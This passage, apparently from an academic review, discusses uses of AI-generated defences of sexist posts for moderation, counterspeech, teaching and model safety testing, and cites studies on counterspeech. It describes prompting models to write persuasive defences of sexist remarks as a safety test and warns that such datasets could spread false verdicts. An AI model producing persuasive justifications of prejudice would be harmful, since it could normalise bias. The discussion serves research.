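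Some suitable material already exists on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, explain it, and give an award to any reply that changes their mind. For *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023) collected 1,586 posts from the forum that implied a stereotype about a group. Gender was the most common subject among the replies that won an award. People who invite others to challenge them are not typical, but they do give their own reasons.

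Even an accurate record of the reasons people give might not explain their beliefs because, on Crandall and Eshleman's account, a person may feel a prejudice before finding a principle to justify it.

### A second reading for moderators

A moderator deciding whether to remove a comment needs to know whether it has a reasonable innocent reading, not how many people would read it that way. A good defence might, for example, stop the moderator from removing a harmless compliment, even if the model that wrote it doesn't mirror society. Aoyagui and colleagues argue that when a question has no single correct answer, a model is most useful if it raises points of view the person has missed, so it shouldn't simply imitate human answers.

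The prompts in the main experiment are badly suited to helping moderators. They required a defence of every post, including the one that called women "accessories", so a moderator can't infer anything about a post from the fact that the model defended it. A useful assistant would have to indicate when the best available defence is weak. Aoyagui and colleagues add that the model should offer other perspectives without being asked, because users can't request a point of view that hasn't occurred to them.

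No study described here tested whether reading a defence makes moderators more accurate. The GPT-3 experiment by Wang, Hee and colleagues does give a reason to show moderators an accusation and a defence together, because either one alone could sway readers.

Explanations may at least save moderators time. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), a paper on generating better explanations of implicit misogyny, cites a 2024 study by Calabrese and colleagues that, according to its title, found that structured explanations make moderators faster. But faster moderators are not necessarily more accurate, and explaining what is wrong with a post is a different task from defending it.

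A trial could give moderators a criticism of a remark, a defence of it, both or neither, and compare their decisions with those of a panel that had read the whole conversation. The panel would know things the moderators had to guess, such as whether the remark was a joke between friends.

### Writing replies to sexist posts

Guo and colleagues suggest that generated defences could help people write counterspeech with an "empathetic tone". They describe such features as proven to be effective against sexist stereotypes, which overstates the evidence. Part of that evidence is *What Makes a Good Counter-Stereotype?* (2023), in which Fraser and colleagues had ChatGPT write replies to 18 common stereotypes using 11 strategies. Four women rated the replies and preferred those that denounced the stereotype, warned of its consequences or showed empathy, but the preferences of four people can't prove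 that such replies work.

Some of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues, 2024). They had ChatGPT write 220 replies to ten stereotypes about women and ten about men. They discarded replies that missed the point or used the wrong strategy, and dropped one strategy that ChatGPT could rarely carry out. Seventy-five people in the United States rated the remaining 185 replies.

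The best-rated strategies were giving facts that contradict the stereotype and pointing out that people of any sex can have the trait. Empathy for the speaker scored below zero on a scale from −1 (not very effective) to 1 (very effective), and humour scored lowest. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest that automated empathy can seem insincere or patronising. On average, 35.8% of the raters thought a given reply could offend someone. One such reply praised women as leaders who can handle their emotions "without shedding a tear", which implies that crying is a weakness.

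All 20 stereotypes were negative descriptions, such as "Women are bad at science". The sacred-duty remark instead praises women and tells them what to do. Fraser and colleagues had found that different kinds of stereotype may need different replies. Empathy might work better with a man who sincerely admires mothers than with one who thinks women can't drive.

Mun and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose the most convincing of six replies to each of ten stereotypes about various groups. Their most common first choice was a reply saying that people in every group vary, and their least common was general denunciation. They also liked replies that named other qualities of the group or gave counterexamples.

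When asked to respond to the ChangeMyView posts, GPT-4 denounced the post in general terms in 55.6% of its replies, compared with 32.6% of the human replies that had changed someone's mind. The size of this gap is uncertain because GPT-4 also classified the replies, and it was poor at recognising denunciation, with an F1 of 0.46 against expert labels.

None of these experiments used a generated defence as an input. ChatGPT received a stereotype and a strategy, while GPT-4 received only the post and a request for help answering it. A defence might have made the replies more specific. For instance, a model might have answered the appeal to family loyalty behind the sacred-duty remark instead of calling the remark a harmful stereotype. But a wrong guess about the speaker's motive could make the reply worse, especially if it sounds condescending.

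### Do the replies change anyone?

Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, who ran the main experiment, have also tested whether replies to stereotypes work. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, they and a fourth researcher measured the effect of the two best-rated strategies on 1,247 people in the United States. A control group read ten exchanges about neutral subjects such as hiking. In the other three groups, five of the ten exchanges contained a stereotype about women, followed by either a neutral reply or a challenge using one of the two strategies.

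Participants then took the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly they sort words under two pairings. In the traditional pairing, women's names share a key with family words and men's names share one with career words. The other pairing swaps them, and the researchers treat a greater slowdown on it as a sign of stronger implicit bias. The four groups did not differ significantly on this test or on direct questions about women's abilities, although participants who read the challenges had rated them about 64 out of 100 for effectiveness.

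People over 35 who had read the factual replies showed less implicit bias than the control group (p = 0.01). Women aged 35 or younger showed more, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.09). The researchers count that result as significant, although the usual threshold is 0.05 and they compared many subgroups. Participants also read only five replies. Still, as with political messages, people's ratings predicted the measured effect poorly.

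Field experiments on social media measure what people do after receiving a reply. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) followed 2,664 users of X who had posted hateful messages. Some received a prewritten reply, others received one that Meta's Llama 3 had tailored to their post, and a control group received none. The replies either asked for empathy with the people attacked or warned of the consequences of such posts.

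| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Prewritten, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Prewritten, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only two effects were statistically significant compared with no reply. The prewritten warning reduced the number of hateful posts by about one per user, and the tailored appeal for empathy made people less likely to delete their post. With 12 such comparisons, even these two could be due to chance. The table does not suggest that tailoring a reply to the post makes it work better. However, in an earlier experiment that used people's ratings, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima and Cresci, 2024) found that tailored replies seemed more persuasive than generic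 ones.

The posts on X were openly hateful, and the empathy was for the targets. An elicited defence would instead help a writer understand the speaker. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Taming toxic talk* by having chatbots talk privately with the speakers. With help from moderators of seven Reddit forums, they invited people whose comments had been removed as toxic, and 893 took part. The chatbots told stories, appealed to the forum's norms or encouraged people to reflect on their behaviour.

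About a fifth of the participants reflected on their behaviour, and 38% did under one approach. Some expressed remorse. Yet over the following month their toxic behaviour did not change significantly compared with a control group who had agreed to take part but had no conversation. These chatbots had access to the speakers' own reasons, which should be better than reasons guessed by a model. If that was not enough to change behaviour, there is little reason to expect much from guessed reasons. However, toxic comments are often outbursts of temper, and a considered belief about women may respond differently.

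*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The study tested four kinds of reply on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets, and asking senders to take the perspective of minorities reduced both hate speech and its spread. Here, too, the speaker had to understand the target rather than the reverse.

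*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* analyses the behaviour of 16,513 newcomers to 104 hateful Reddit forums. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, Lee (2024) reports that only hostile replies changed users' behaviour. The replies were not randomly assigned, so the newcomers who received hostile ones may have differed from the rest. The finding still challenges the recommendation to use an empathetic tone.

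Counterspeech can also be aimed at bystanders. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot's counterspeech on people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Participants found the chatbot credible, but its shallow reasoning made it less persuasive. Poor replies discouraged some participants from joining in and provoked others to step in. Replies that appealed to reason worked better than those that appealed to emotion, especially when the tone was friendly.

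The best argument for using elicited defences in counterspeech is that a reply addressing the actual reasoning behind a remark should seem less shallow. Researchers could test this by comparing four replies to the same post. One would be written without preparation, and the others would draw on a generated denial, a perspective report, and the reasons given by someone who holds the view. If the last reply worked best, it would be worth asking such people for their reasons instead of having a model imagine them.

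### Teaching

None of the studies described here tested generated defences in a classroom. A teacher could give students the defence of the "accessories" remark and ask them to find where it fails. Weak arguments are useful for this exercise because they let students practise separating a respectable value from a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

A teacher could also use Earl Percy's speech of 1873, which has the advantage of being sincere. A generated defence is more flexible because the teacher can request one for a remark that students have heard. A trial could compare lessons using each kind of material with a lesson that uses only criticism. Afterwards, students would explain a new remark from a supporter's point of view, and supporters would judge whether the explanation was fair.

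The trial should also measure the students' own attitudes. The possible increase in bias among younger women came from exchanges in which a reply challenged the stereotype, so a teacher can't assume that answering sexist claims makes exposure to them harmless.

### Testing models

Testing whether a model will defend sexist posts is the use with the best support, because the generated text is itself the evidence. Researchers can ask the model for a defence without knowing anything about the people who agree with the post. The main experiment did this and showed that models could label a post sexist and still defend it, which a detection test alone would not have shown.

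Such a test can't measure how persuasive the defence would be. Guo and colleagues argue that measuring convincingness makes sense only for a clearly defined task with prompts designed for it. A safety test has such a task, since the danger depends on how well a defence persuades. But making the prompts more persuasive would also make the resulting texts riskier to publish.

### Publishing the arguments

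Guo and colleagues published the generated arguments on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models and data. Others can therefore check the analysis even after a developer withdraws a commercial model and nobody can regenerate its answers. The arguments add little to what a determined person could get from a chatbot.

A less obvious risk is that the file of defences could be used to train models. Each defence was meant to begin by stating that the post is not sexist, although the post is labelled sexist in EDOS. Someone who trains a model on the file without reading the paper could teach it thousands of false verdicts. Future models may also be trained on the file by accident, which would make the same posts less useful for testing them.

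The paper warns that its examples might be offensive and upsetting. That warning suits the posts better than the defences, many of which are polite. Readers of the defences need to know that a model was instructed to write each one and that the conclusion may be false. Every entry should include this notice, because people copy individual texts out of a dataset. Nejadgholi and colleagues released their replies with a description of suitable uses and a reminder to check the facts. Researchers could also publish the criticisms openly and give the defences only to people who agree to conditions.

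Raters are exposed to more of these defences than readers are. Two people assessed each of the 600 pairs in the main experiment, so if the six raters shared the work equally, each read 400 arguments, half of them defending sexism. *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025) describes stricter limits for a similar task, in which each rater had 100 examples and about three weeks to finish, and could withdraw at any time. Withdrawing may be harder for people close to the project, as the six raters in the main experiment were. Protections for raters usually aim to spare them distress, but reading hundreds of defences might also make sexism seem more normal to them. Researchers could check for this by having raters judge the same few posts before and after the work.

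### Would a perspective report do?

A perspective report seems better than a persuasive denial for every use except testing models. A moderator or teacher can use the report to learn what a supporter might be thinking, including motives that a moral defence leaves out, such as resentment, habit or a wish to amuse friends.

The gain in safety is modest, since deleting a few words can turn a report of a defence into the defence itself. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) similarly warns that techniques for tailoring helpful replies could also produce manipulative ones at scale. It recommends human review and openness about the use of AI.

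Reports make claims about real people, so a model that confidently explains what "men who say this" believe may be repeating a stereotype, which a teacher might then pass on as fact. The request should therefore ask for several possible reasons, presented as guesses unless the model can cite evidence such as a survey or interviews.

Researchers would still need to ask models for denials and justifications to find out whether the models refuse and how persuasive the texts are. They could publish the prompts, the refusal rates and a few examples, each with a rebuttal beside it, and keep the rest of the texts private.
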